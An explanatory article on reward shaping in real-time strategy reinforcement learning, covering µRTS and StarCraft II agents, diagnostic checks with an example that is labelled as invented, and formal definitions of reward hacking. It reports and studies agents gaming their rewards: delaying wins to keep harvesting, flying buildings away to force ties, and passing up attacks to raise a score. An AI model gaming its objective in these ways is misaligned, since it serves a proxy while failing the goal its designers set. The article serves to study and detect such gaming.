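Huang and colleagues compared two ways for an agent to command all its units. One is Unit Action Simulation. If a player has a base and two workers waiting for orders on a 4×5 map, the program calls the policy three times. Each time, the policy picks one unit and an action, and the program computes a provisional game state in which that unit has started to act, along with any reward. The policy bases its next choice on that state. Once all three units have orders, the program discards the provisional states and sends the orders to the real game together.

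Under Gridnet, the program calls the policy once, and the policy chooses an action for every cell on the map. Here it chooses 20 actions, and the game ignores the 17 for cells where the player has no unit.

The two methods also assign credit differently. Suppose one worker starts harvesting while the other walks into an empty corner. Unit Action Simulation credits the +1 to the harvesting order, while Gridnet credits it to the whole set of orders, so training makes the pointless walk more probable too. Unit Action Simulation doesn't separate credit completely, because an order's return includes later rewards. If the walking worker gets its order first, that order's return still includes the +1 from one step later. But the value network makes a separate prediction for each provisional state, which makes it easier to distinguish useful orders from useless ones during training.

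### More production, similar results

Huang and colleagues describe a typical comparison of the two methods, both with masking, in which the Gridnet agents had a much higher shaped return but a similar sparse return. The Gridnet agents built more barracks, produced more combat units and harvested more effectively. They also learned to harvest with three workers, which Huang and colleagues had not seen any existing bot do.

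Harvesting with three workers may simply be good play, and a player with more combat units should find it easier to win. But the extra production can't help if the units appear after the game is decided. Huang and colleagues don't report how many barracks and units the agents produced or when they produced them, so their comparison can't show how much of the production was useful.

They suspect the difference comes from how the two methods assign credit, but they did not test this. They also do not explain why shared credit would lead to more barracks instead of just making learning less precise. A direct test would keep Unit Action Simulation but give every order in a tick the total reward for that tick.

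Other differences could also explain the result. Gridnet networks usually had more parameters and trained on stretches of 512 steps from each game, compared with 256 for Unit Action Simulation. Discounting may also matter. If each order under Unit Action Simulation counts as a separate step, distant rewards shrink faster when several units need orders in the same tick. With two orders per tick on average, the +4 for a combat unit 100 ticks away would be worth 0.54 now, compared with 1.46 under Gridnet, so the agent would have less reason to build a barracks.

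A later paper, *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments*, compares the best agent from each method with a new agent that uses a transformer, a network that processes each unit, building and resource cell as a separate item. The new agent trained on the same map with the same reward weights.

| Agent | Training steps | Time limit in tests | Shaped return | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
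| Unit Action Simulation | 300 million | 4,000 ticks | 137.6 | 91% |
| Gridnet | 300 million | 4,000 ticks | 180.8 | 89% |
| Transformer | 100 million | 2,000 ticks | 189.7 | 76% |

The Gridnet agent collected 43 more points than the Unit Action Simulation agent, but its win rate was two percentage points lower. The difference in win rate could be chance, since each figure comes from a single agent. A win adds only 10 points, so the result of the game accounts for less than a tenth of any of these returns.

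The transformer agent had the highest shaped return and the lowest win rate. *Transformers as Policies* reports that in recordings the agent appears to destroy all but one of the opponent's units and then keep harvesting, first its own resources and then the opponent's. It eventually killed the last unit to end the game, though this did not always work. Almost half of its shaped reward in training came from harvesting, and its win rate fell toward the end.

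This is the clearest case in µRTS of an agent delaying a win to collect more reward. It matches the earlier calculation, in which harvesting one resource every ten steps is enough to offset the delay. *Transformers as Policies* attributes the behavior to the reward design, arguing that the 20-point difference between winning and losing was too small, but it does not test a larger difference. The table overstates how much worse the agent was at winning, because the agent had half as long to finish its test games and a third as much training.

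The same reward weights did not lead to overproduction on an 8×8 map, where the bases are closer together and there are half as many resources. A second transformer agent, trained on that map, attacked early with workers and earned almost no reward from barracks or combat units. Its shaped return was only 84.9, but it won 91% of its games.

More production can help a player who has too little of it. Leenders and colleagues trained an agent to follow strategic commands, then tested it with commands that stayed fixed throughout each game. When they told it to stop producing workers, it had at most four workers in 95% of games. When they told it to expand its workforce, it typically reached six. It scored 0.49 on average under the command to stop, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and about 0.80 under the other economy commands with the same choices of combat units.

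The right number of barracks and units also depends on the opponent. Leenders and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent, which received no commands, won all 100 games against TMA, a competition-winning bot, while producing fewer than two combat units per game. Its workers usually destroyed TMA's base by tick 425. Playing the same way, the agent lost 98 of 100 games to a stronger opponent.

### Similar shaped returns, different results

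The shaped reward also tracked winning only loosely across random seeds. In almost all their experiments, Huang and colleagues found that agents trained in the same way but with different seeds had similar shaped returns, while their sparse returns could differ drastically. They call this a common drawback of reward shaping and say that agents sometimes overfit to the shaped reward.

The scale of the rewards explains part of this pattern. If one agent wins half its games and another wins 90%, with no draws, their average sparse returns are 0 and 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. If nothing else differs, the second agent's shaped return is only 8 points higher, which is about 6% of the 137.6 that the best agent collected. The two agents could look almost the same on a graph of shaped returns.

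Discounting shrinks the difference further, so an agent can come close to the best shaped return it can find and still have a serious weakness that makes it lose games.

Large differences in sparse return don't by themselves prove that an agent is gaming its reward, because a small change in strategy can reverse the result against a predictable bot. Leenders and colleagues' agent won all eight games against CoacAI when they told it to produce light units from a particular position, but lost all eight when they told it to produce heavy units from the same position. Both types earn the same reward per unit, so the production reward doesn't directly favor the one that wins. Agents with different seeds could therefore settle on different strategies, with some winning far more often, even if none of them tried to prolong a game.

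Training on the shaped reward can produce an agent with a 91% win rate, but an average run may do worse because results differ between seeds. Huang and colleagues chose the agent by its sparse return, so they used the real goal to select among agents trained on the proxy. In their online report, they advise anyone reproducing the agent to run several seeds, because the sparse return varies more.

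### How the best agent won

The best agent used Unit Action Simulation, trained against CoacAI and three other bots, and had a deeper network than the original. It did produce combat units, but against CoacAI it usually did so only after its worker rush. It could therefore collect the reward for them when it was already close to winning.

The agent won 91% of its 1,300 games, but this probably overstates how well it did against serious opponents, because two of the 13 bots it faced were test bots that had never competed, one random and one passive. Still, Huang and colleagues report that it outperformed every bot in the pool. An agent that mainly prolonged games would be unlikely to do so well, even with the longer time limit.

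Agents trained only against CoacAI often lost to simple bots such as WorkerRush. Adding the other three bots to training, with the reward unchanged, helped the Gridnet agents considerably and the Unit Action Simulation agents a little. At least some of the earlier losses therefore came from a lack of experience with other strategies.

### The barracks that Droplet kept destroying

The best agent had the most trouble with Droplet, a bot that placed third in the 2019 µRTS competition. Droplet usually attacks with workers and searches through possible moves to improve its attack. It tended to destroy the agent's first barracks, and the agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources. With more resources left, Droplet could produce more workers and win. The agent usually won if it protected its first barracks and combat units.

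The agent seems to favor buildings, even though a barracks on its own earns 4.8 less reward than workers produced with the same resources, under the resource requirements assumed earlier. Those workers might also help the agent defend itself.

The +4 for each combat unit gives the agent a better reason to rebuild. If a new barracks survives long enough to produce ten light units, the agent earns 20 more than it would by spending the same resources on workers. Before discounting, another attempt is worthwhile if the barracks has more than about a 24% chance of surviving that long. But an agent rewarded only for winning could also have good reason to try again, because the agent usually won when its barracks survived. Repeated rebuilding would serve neither goal if Droplet's workers were certain to destroy every new barracks.

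Huang and colleagues give a simpler explanation. The agent rarely lost its first barracks against other bots, so it had little chance to learn how to respond. In most of its training games, building a barracks when it had none was a sensible move, and it kept doing this against Droplet.

The agent's limited information may help explain such a habit. The policy chooses from the current state of the game, which contains no record of earlier attempts. After a barracks is destroyed, the game may look much as it would if the agent had never built one. The agent also can't see its full stock of resources, because the grid distinguishes only 0, 1, 2, 3 and "4 or more". A base holding 30 resources looks the same as one holding five, so the agent gets little warning that its attempts are using up the stock.

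A habit formed in training therefore explains the Droplet games better than reward gaming does. The shaped reward may have strengthened the habit by making combat units valuable, but the agent was losing these games and failing to collect that reward too. An agent successfully gaming the reward would have kept its barracks or spent its resources on something else.

Training against Droplet would test this explanation. If the agent learned to defend its barracks under the same reward, inexperience would be the likely cause. Huang and colleagues wanted to include such bots in future training but noted that the bots' searches slow training considerably.

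Leenders and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent beat Droplet in 96 of 100 games without having trained against it. It had played a wider range of opponents than the 2021 agent, including earlier versions of itself, which fits the idea that the 2021 agent lacked experience. But its reward also gave much less for production, so the improvement could have come from the opponents, the reward or something else in the training. The result comes from a single training run.

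In their tests, a Gridnet agent distributed with Gym-µRTS was among the strongest players on the map where it had trained. It lost every game on two maps of the same size with the bases in different positions, even against the bot that plays mostly at random.

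## Why did StarCraft II agents rewarded with the game's score build almost nothing?

StarCraft II keeps a score, so researchers can use it as a shaped reward without choosing any weights by hand. In the paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) rewarded agents for raising this score. Most of the agents left their starting workers mining and built nothing, and none learned to win a game against the easiest built-in opponent. The score gave them little reason to build an army, but it did give them a reason to produce more workers, and most didn't do that either. So their play looks more like a failure to learn than an exploitation of the reward.

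Later systems have surpassed these results. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level two years later, and *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) reports that a program written by a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels of the built-in opponent.

### What the score counts

The Blizzard score, which players see at the end of a game, adds up a player's unspent resources, researched upgrades, and all units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Vinyals and colleagues made the running score available at every step, so that an agent could be rewarded for the change in it. µRTS instead rewards agents for individual events.

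The score rises when a player mines resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. Spending resources doesn't change the score, because a purchase counts for as much as it cost. A barracks, for example, takes 150 minerals from the player's stock and adds 150 to the value of the player's buildings.

Constructing the barracks does take time, though. The experiments used Terran, one of the game's three races, whose workers can't mine while constructing a building. The table compares three choices for a player with 12 workers and 150 unspent minerals. It uses the game's standard prices and construction times, assumes each worker mines one mineral per second, and leaves out everything else the player owns.

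| | Keep mining | Construct a barracks | Train a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent minerals after the order | 150 | 0 | 100 |
| Value of the purchase | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Score after the order | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Minerals mined in the next 46 seconds | 552 | 506 | 586 |
| Score after 46 seconds | 702 | 656 | 736 |

The agent loses 46 points of mining by building the barracks. Producing marines, the basic Terran combat unit, doesn't earn those points back, because each marine adds only what it cost. Under the 2021 µRTS weights, the +4 for each combat unit could make up for building a barracks.

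An army can still protect the score by preventing losses. If the enemy destroyed the agent's base and all 12 workers, the agent would lose about 1,000 points. But the agent makes about three decisions per second and has a discount factor of 0.99. At that rate, a loss of 1,000 points five minutes away counts for only about 0.1 points now, while the mining lost by building the barracks counts for about 25.

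Winning doesn't raise the score either, because the score doesn't include the opponent's losses. The reward for winning in the earlier condition for delaying a win is therefore zero, so any income makes waiting worthwhile. An agent that maximised the score perfectly would produce many workers, expand to new bases and defend them. It would attack only to remove a threat, and would leave a harmless opponent alive as long as resources remained to mine.

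That would be a clear case of specification gaming, but the 2017 agents didn't get nearly that far.

### Agents that left their workers alone

The agents played Terran against Terran on Abyssal Reef LE, a map used in professional matches. A game still undecided after 30 minutes counted as a tie. Vinyals and colleagues tried three types of neural network and trained each type 100 times, choosing the settings at random for each run. Each run lasted 600 million decisions, enough for more than 100,000 full-length games.

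Agents rewarded with the Blizzard score settled on strategies that Vinyals and colleagues call trivial, which avoided taking workers away from mining. Most agents just kept the initial mining going.

An agent can reach this strategy by learning to do less. Workers repeat their mining trips automatically, so income continues until the agent interrupts them, which an untrained agent does constantly. *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017) shows an agent early in training that fails to keep its workers mining, a task people find trivial. Leaving the workers alone therefore raises the score quickly. After that, many new actions, such as sending a worker to construct a building, lower the score again.

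Training another worker is an exception, because the base produces it while the existing workers keep mining. Under the assumptions in the table, a new worker brings in nearly 600 minerals over ten minutes. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, that future mining is worth about 23 points when the agent orders the worker. The gain shrinks once workers crowd the mineral fields, but a player can then expand to a new base. An agent that kept only its starting workers therefore scored far below the highest score available.

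The learning algorithm helps explain why the agents missed this gain. Vinyals and colleagues used Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), a policy gradient method that estimates the return from a limited number of rewards and a prediction:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n v_\theta(s_{t+n})$$

The sum contains the rewards the agent receives over the next $n$ decisions. The last term, $v_\theta$, is the network's prediction of all later rewards. In these experiments $n was at most 40, or about 13 seconds of play. A worker takes 12 seconds to train and must then walk to the minerals and carry its first load back, so almost all of its benefit falls outside the sum. The agent learns about that benefit only if the network already predicts more income from 13 workers than from 12. The network has little chance to learn this while the agent rarely trains workers.

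The controls made discovery even harder. An agent had roughly 100 million possible actions, and it had to select a building or worker before giving it an order. To keep the networks simple, Vinyals and colleagues had each agent choose where to click independently of its command, so in any given situation it couldn't prefer one part of the screen for selecting a worker and another for placing a building.

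### The same failure when the reward is the task

The agents also failed to produce when production was what the researchers wanted. Vinyals and colleagues released seven mini-games that each test one part of StarCraft II, including two that test the economy and production.

In CollectMineralsAndGas, the agent starts with a limited base and its reward is the total amount of resources it collects before time runs out. To do well, it must produce more workers and expand. In BuildMarines, the reward is the number of marines the agent builds. Neither game has an enemy to defeat, so the agent can't raise its reward in ways that make it less likely to win.

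The table gives average scores. Each figure for the trained agents of 2017 comes from the best of many training runs. The last two rows come from *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues trained newer agents on the same mini-games.

| Player | Resources collected | Marines produced |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal commands | 12 | Less than 1 |
| Best of many untrained networks | 2,318 | 8 |
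| Network adapted from Atari games, 2017 | 3,356 | Less than 1 |
| Convolutional network, 2017 | 3,978 | 3 |
| Convolutional network with memory, 2017 | 3,351 | 6 |
| Novice human | 6,880 | 138 |
| Grandmaster human | 7,566 | 133 |
| Relational agent, 2018 | 4,906 | 123 |
| Control agent, 2018 | 5,055 | 120 |

In CollectMineralsAndGas, only the best convolutional agent learned to produce more workers and send them to mine, and it still collected little more than half as much as the novice. The other two networks finished within five points of each other, and Zambaldi and colleagues list another earlier agent that scored 3,345. These similar scores suggest that the starting workers collect about 3,350 when an agent leaves them alone. The best agent collected about 19% more, roughly what two or three extra workers would add to the starting 12.

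Vinyals and colleagues note that agents made the same mistake in this mini-game and in the full game, keeping the initial mining going but building nothing further. In the mini-game, this can't be specification gaming, because the reward measured the task itself and the agents scored badly on it. The same weakness could have produced the same behavior in the full game, even under a better reward.

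BuildMarines requires a longer chain of steps. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019) lists them as building workers, collecting resources, building supply depots, building barracks and then training marines. The agent gets no reward until the last step. Vinyals and colleagues made the task easier by removing every unnecessary command, but the best trained agent still averaged only six marines.

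The game lasts 900 seconds, according to *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment*, so the novice produced a marine about every six and a half seconds and the agent one every two and a half minutes. An agent with the same type of network once produced 62 marines in one game, so such agents could complete the chain, but not reliably.

On this task, the best untrained network did slightly better than the agents trained for 600 million decisions. Vinyals and colleagues generated many networks with random weights, tested each for 20 games and kept the one with the highest average, which was eight marines.

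A small student project had a similar result. Alghanem and Keerthana P G (2018), in *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II*, trained an agent on BuildMarines, but it learned only to send some workers to mine. It never tried the other actions and scored zero. This adds little evidence, since training stopped after 4,000 games, when the project ran out of storage.

The 2018 results are more informative, because the agents' scores in BuildMarines rose from 6 to 123 while the reward stayed the same. Zambaldi and colleagues credit several changes, including a better learning algorithm, settings tuned for exploration and credit assignment, and longer training (10 billion steps, almost 17 times as many as in 2017). Their agents also chose a command first and then where to click, so the position could depend on the command. All of these changes were made together, so the scores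 don't show how much each one helped.

Most of the 2017 shortfall in marines was therefore a learning failure that better methods could fix without a new reward. Resource collection improved less, and even the better of the two 2018 agents collected only about 73% as much as the novice, possibly because expanding to a second base takes longer to raise income than training a worker does.

These improvements wouldn't necessarily have produced an army in the full game. The BuildMarines reward counts every marine, while a marine adds only its price to the Blizzard score. A stronger learner trained on the Blizzard score might have produced more workers and bases but still had little incentive to attack.

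### Flying away from defeat

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with a sparse reward based only on the game's result, which they call the real reward they care about. None of these agents developed a workable strategy for the full game either, but the most successful one learned to avoid constant losses.

Terran players can fly some of their buildings. The opponent must destroy all of a player's buildings to win, so the agent flew its buildings out of attack range. The easiest built-in opponent had trouble destroying them within 30 minutes. When time ran out, the game was a tie, and the agent got 0 instead of −1.

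An agent can therefore game a reward that depends only on the result. The designers wanted it to learn to play StarCraft II, but it improved its reward by prolonging games until the time limit ended them without a winner. Discounting would encourage the same behavior even when the buildings couldn't escape forever, because a later defeat reduces the return less than an early one.

Hiding was a poor strategy even by the agent's own reward, since a win was worth a full point more than a tie. Like the agents that only mined, this agent had learned a strategy that modestly improved its reward and had not found the much better one. The tactic can still be defended, because a tie is better than a loss and a human player in a hopeless position might do the same. Krakovna and colleagues concede that no objective test settles such cases.

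Counting a tie as a loss would have closed the loophole, but it probably wouldn't have taught the agent to win. The agent never won, so it would have received −1 in every game.

### When the score rises but the wins don't

An agent has to learn to produce before it can choose production over winning. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, made production much easier to learn by turning common sequences of commands from replays of expert games into single actions. The agent could then construct a building, for example, without having to discover each click.

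They also split the agent into parts. Every eight seconds, a controller chose between a policy for running the base and one for fighting, and the chosen policy acted once per second. The agents played Protoss, another of the three races, against Terran on a small map. They could produce only two types of combat unit, and games lasted at most 15 minutes. The agents trained against weak opponents first, then stronger ones.

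With these simplifications, agents did learn to build. Pang and colleagues describe agents that produced workers, then switched to soldiers when they had nearly enough workers, and attacked when they had enough soldiers. Their best version won 93 of 100 games against level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat.

Pang and colleagues compared the Blizzard score with rewards for the game's result and a reward they designed themselves. They found that an agent's score was sometimes out of proportion to its win rate, especially against weak opponents. In their example, at level 2, an agent trying to raise its score could pass up an attack on the enemy base that was its best opportunity to win.

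This is closer to specification gaming than anything the 2017 agents did with the same score, because the agent was getting better at the proxy while passing up the real goal. It also fits the definition of the score, which rises as the agent mines but not when it destroys the enemy.

A general lack of skill is a less likely explanation, because Pang and colleagues report that agents rewarded only for the result did well against weak opponents, as did agents with the handcrafted reward. An agent with this design could therefore learn to finish such games if winning was part of its reward. But the evidence for missed attacks is a training curve and a short description. It doesn't include a count of how often agents had a chance to attack or how often they took it.

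Rewarding only the result worked less well against level 7, where an agent has fewer wins to learn from. The handcrafted reward helped there, even though it gave credit for the number of workers, buildings and combat units. It also rewarded the result and penalized time, so an agent had a reason to use what it produced and to finish quickly.

Pang and colleagues tried another version that replaced the unit and building counts with parts of the game's detailed score. The base policy's reward used the total value of units and buildings and the idle time of workers and production buildings. The fighting policy's reward used the value of the enemy units and buildings it destroyed. This version did only slightly worse than the best one. The ordinary Blizzard score leaves out the enemy's losses and the game's result, and those omissions may have mattered more than counting the value of what the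 agent owned.

Even agents with the handcrafted reward sometimes failed to finish their games. One version, which used a neural network to choose where to attack, won only 39% to 47% of its games at levels 3 to 5, and Pang and colleagues say many of its results at levels other than 7 were ties. It struggled to destroy every enemy building because some were hidden. Another version could also attack a list of fixed positions that the researchers had supplied, and it won 97% to 100% of its games at the same levels, so the first version's problem was probably finding the hidden buildings.

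## How can one tell a gamed reward from weak play?

An agent that produces many units but rarely wins may be gaming its reward, or it may just play badly. The best test is to change the reward and see whether the behavior changes. If an agent stops delaying wins once combat units earn less reward, the reward for combat units probably caused the delay. Retraining takes time, though, and one can rule out some explanations first by checking the agent's logs and replays.

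### Three explanations for a low win rate

An agent that games its reward collects a lot of shaped reward but wins few games. An agent that failed to explore gets little shaped reward and also wins few games, because it never found the useful actions. An agent can also do well on both measures in training and then lose to an unfamiliar opponent, because its strategy only worked against the opponents it trained against.

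| Diagnosis | Shaped return | Wins | Other evidence | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed reward | High | Low | The agent passes up wins, and stops doing so when the reward changes | The µRTS transformer agent that kept harvesting when one enemy unit was left; Pang and colleagues' StarCraft II agents that passed up attacks |
| Failure to explore | Low | Low | Useful actions are rare even when they earn a reward | StarCraft II agents that left their first workers mining, and scored low in the mini-games too |
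| Habit that fails against a new opponent | High in training | High in training, low in the test | Training against the new opponent fixes the problem | The best 2021 µRTS agent against Droplet; agents trained only against CoacAI that lost to WorkerRush |

Judging whether a score is high or low requires a standard of comparison. For the StarCraft II mini-games, Vinyals and colleagues had the scores of a novice and a grandmaster. In µRTS, a researcher can let a good scripted bot play and calculate how much shaped reward it would have earned.

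Some agents don't fit neatly into the table. The 2020 agent that was still playing at tick 6,000 may have put off winning at first and later been unable to win. The StarCraft II agent that flew its buildings away gamed a reward based only on the result, so comparing shaped and sparse returns would not have revealed this.

### Seven checks

The cheaper checks come first. None of the first four is enough to establish that an agent is gaming its reward.

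1. Plot the shaped return and the sparse return over training, and look for one rising while the other stalls or falls. Leave the reward for winning out of the shaped return, since it makes the two curves rise together. Plot wins, draws and losses separately as well, because an agent can raise its sparse return by turning losses into draws. Huang and colleagues plotted both returns for each seed, but they smoothed the curves heavily, which can hide a sudden fall.

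2. Split the shaped return by source. Two agents with the same total may have earned it from attacks or from harvesting, and a growing share from production is a reason to look further.

3. Log the numbers of workers, idle workers and barracks over time, along with unspent resources, the time of the first attack and the time of the win. Count finished units as well as orders, because µRTS agents earn the reward when they give the order. Idle workers and large unspent stocks suggest weak play, since an agent that was good at collecting production rewards would put them to use.

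4. Compare several seeds. If every agent puts off winning, the cause is probably something they share, such as the reward or the opponents. If only one does, the reward may still be at fault, because the other agents may not have found the loophole.

5. Watch replays in which the agent could have won but didn't. To check that a win was available, copy the position and let a strong bot take over. If the bot nearly always wins quickly, give the original agent the same position with no resources left to harvest or spend. An agent that now attacks and wins already knew how to finish.

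6. Remove or reweight one reward, retrain several agents, and see whether the behavior follows. It helps to continue training the existing agent, because a new agent may never learn to produce units without the reward. A second copy should train for equally long on the old reward, to show what extra training does by itself. Huang and Ontañón came close to this test by comparing agents that did and didn't receive the shaped reward, but action guidance also changed the training method.

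7. Change the opponent. If the agent wins in training and starts losing only against a new strategy, inexperience is the likelier explanation. Training against the new opponent, with the reward unchanged, tests this directly.

### A worked example with invented logs

All the numbers in this example are invented. Agents A and B trained with the 2021 µRTS reward, the Gridnet method and the same opponents, but with different random seeds. Each agent played 100 games of up to 2,000 ticks each. Agent A won 90, drew 4 and lost 6, while Agent B won 40, drew 55 and lost 5. Their average shaped returns were equal.

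| Source of reward (invented averages per game) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the game | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Harvesting | 30.0 | 46.0 |
| Workers | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Buildings | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Combat units | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| Attacks | 35.4 | 10.1 |
| Shaped return before discounting | 120.0 | 120.0 |

Agent B earned about 30 points less from attacking and winning, and made up the whole difference by harvesting and producing more. The training curves also point to a problem. Between 100 million and 300 million steps, Agent B's shaped return rose from 85 to 120, but its win rate fell from 55% to 40%. Agent A improved on both measures.

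These figures would also fit an agent that had become better at production and worse at fighting, so the next step is to look at how Agent B's games unfolded. In a typical draw, Agent B had seven combat units by tick 1,400, and the opponent had only a base and one worker. Agent B's workers were rarely idle, and it spent its resources soon after collecting them, but it did not attack.

Over the last 600 ticks, Agent B harvested 24 resources and ordered 11 combat units. This earned it 68 points, or about 0.11 per tick, slightly more than the 0.1 needed to make waiting worthwhile. The reward therefore favored this behavior.

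Agent B might still have been unable to win these games. To check, the researcher copies all 55 drawn games at tick 1,400 and lets Agent A take over. Agent A wins 52 of them within 200 ticks. The researcher then gives Agent B the same positions, but removes the resources from the map and its base. Agent B attacks and wins 47 of the games, so in most of the draws it had a winning position and the skill to use it.

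If Agent A had also failed to win, the positions would have been harder than they looked. If Agent B had stood still after losing its resources, that would probably have meant it hadn't learned how to finish a game.

Two more seeds give shaped returns of 118 and 121, with win rates of 86% and 44%. So two of the four agents put off winning, and one can't tell which two from the shaped return.

In the last test, the researcher lowers the reward for a combat unit from 4 points to 1. The same 24 resources and 11 units would now score 35 points, or 0.06 per tick, which is too little to make waiting worthwhile. Four copies of Agent B train for another 50 million steps on the new reward, and their average win rate rises to 84%. Four other copies train for the same number of steps on the old reward and win 38% of their games.

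Agent B also draws about as often against a bot it has never faced as against its training opponents, so unfamiliarity does not explain the draws. The evidence points to a gamed reward. The case would be fairly strong even without the retraining, but a habit of waiting learned early in training could then explain most of the remaining evidence.

### When is a worker count hackable?

Researchers have also tried to define reward hacking formally. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as a relation between two reward functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

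$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other.

Suppose $J_1$ is the average number of workers an agent produces and $J_2$ is its probability of winning. Three policies produce one, four and eight workers and win 10%, 50% and 90% of their games, respectively. Among these three, more workers always go with more wins, so the pair $(J_1, J_2)$ is unhackable. Adding a fourth policy that produces 20 workers and wins 40% of its games makes the pair hackable, because switching from eight workers to 20 raises the worker count but lowers the win rate.

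Leaving something out of a reward can have the same effect. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A reward for workers leaves out the army and the result of the game.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxy is safe by this definition when an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities. A pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

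A worker count doesn't rank policies by how often they win, so it is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. This doesn't mean that a particular agent has hacked it, or that training will produce one that does. Skalse and colleagues make this distinction and call their definition arguably too strict. A designer can use the definition to spot a risky reward before training, but not to tell Agent B from an agent that simply plays badly.

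Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition that applies to a trained agent. They start with a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which represents the behavior the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. A proxy $\tilde R$ is reasonable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ in that behavior:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

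Here the expectation runs over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Each $J$ is the average reward, with later rewards counting less, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. An agent that maximised that reward would lose on purpose, but it would not be hacking a good proxy.

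The rewards for producing a worker and for winning almost never arrive on the same step, so their step-by-step correlation is close to zero. A practical solution is to treat each game as one step and compare the number of workers produced with the result.

Suppose a base player produces between one and five workers, each number equally often. It wins 20% of its games with one worker, and each additional worker raises this by 15 percentage points. Its overall win rate is 50%, and the correlation between workers and wins is about 0.42, so the worker count is a reasonable proxy. An agent trained to maximise workers that produces 20 per game has hacked the reward if it wins 30% of its games, but not if it wins 60%, even if a better player could win 90%.

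Whether an agent counts as hacking its reward depends on the base policy it is compared with. Agent B wins 40% of its games, while an earlier version of it won 55%. If shaped reward and winning were correlated in the earlier version's games, Agent B is hacking its reward relative to that version. It isn't relative to an untrained agent, because an untrained agent almost never wins. Comparing an agent with its earlier version is useful because it shows whether further training on the shaped reward made the agent worse at winning.

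*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, and uses it in a proof that rules out hacking for a repaired reward.

### Do stronger agents game their rewards more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then measured how the agents did on the true goal. They made agents stronger mainly by enlarging the neural network, but also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

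The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these, it fell sharply at some network size because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. In one traffic task, the agent was meant to shorten journeys but was rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged the car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

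Stronger agents did not always play worse. When Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally survived longer and scored more game points.

Of the StarCraft II agents trained on the Blizzard score, only the more capable ones, trained by Pang and colleagues, seemed to put the score ahead of winning. This fits the pattern but is weak support for it, because those agents also had different controls, opponents and training methods from the 2017 agents. In µRTS, Huang and colleagues found no strong correlation between network size and performance, though their networks differed in design as well as size.

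Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, using 30 runs of each agent. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start, but it was often still strongly positive, even when the agent was hacking its reward. So a designer who finds that games with more workers usually end in wins can't conclude that a reward for workers is safe.

Because the true reward may be hard to observe, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing them with a trusted one. Their detectors measured how differently the two agents would act in the same situations. The researchers scored each detector by how often it would rate a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents to classify,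 so the exact scores are uncertain.

In an RTS game, this kind of detector could mistake a good new strategy for gaming. For example, it might flag the Gridnet agents just for harvesting with three workers. A researcher would still have to look at the results and replays.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) divides reward hacking into six categories, including specification gaming, optimising a poorly correlated proxy, exploiting bugs and tampering with the reward itself. An agent that keeps producing units instead of winning could belong to either of the first two, and checking its code and logs could rule out bugs and tampering. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses limiting how strongly an agent optimises a flawed objective. For an RTS agent, that could mean stopping training when its win rate starts to fall, even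 if its shaped return is still rising.

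## Can buildings and workers be rewarded without changing which play is best?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a designer can reward an agent for gaining workers or buildings without changing which policies are best. For this to work, the designer must subtract the reward when the agent loses them, and subtract whatever remains when the game ends. But training may still fail to find the best policies, and designers often use looser schemes that remove only some of the reasons to overproduce.

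### Paying for gains and charging for losses

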